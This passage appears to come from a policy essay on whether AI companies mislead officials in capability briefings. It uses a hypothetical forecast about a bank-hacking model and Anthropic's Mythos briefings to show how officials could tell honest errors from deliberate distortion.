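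A developer whose forecasts lean in one direction isn't necessarily misleading officials on purpose, however. Suppose Birch tells a ministry in January that a model able to break into a bank will exist by June. Independent forecasters predict the following June, and the model arrives in December, so both were off by six months, in opposite directions. If Birch's own planning documents from January also give June, the company made an honest mistake, but if they give December, it told the ministry something it didn't believe. Officials can only distinguish the two cases by seeing the internal estimate, which is the document they are least likely to have.

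Comparing notes of what a company told different departments in the same week would also help, because it would reveal any contradiction without the need to wait for a test.

The Mythos briefings would be the natural place to start looking for distortion, because the model has also been tested independently. Notes from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the House committee would show what Anthropic told officials. It may have said only that Mythos could exploit flaws, which UK AISI and Epoch AI later confirmed, or it may also have said that Mythos could defeat a well-run bank's defences, which nobody had tested. The sessions for House staff were classified, and no agency has published its notes from the others.
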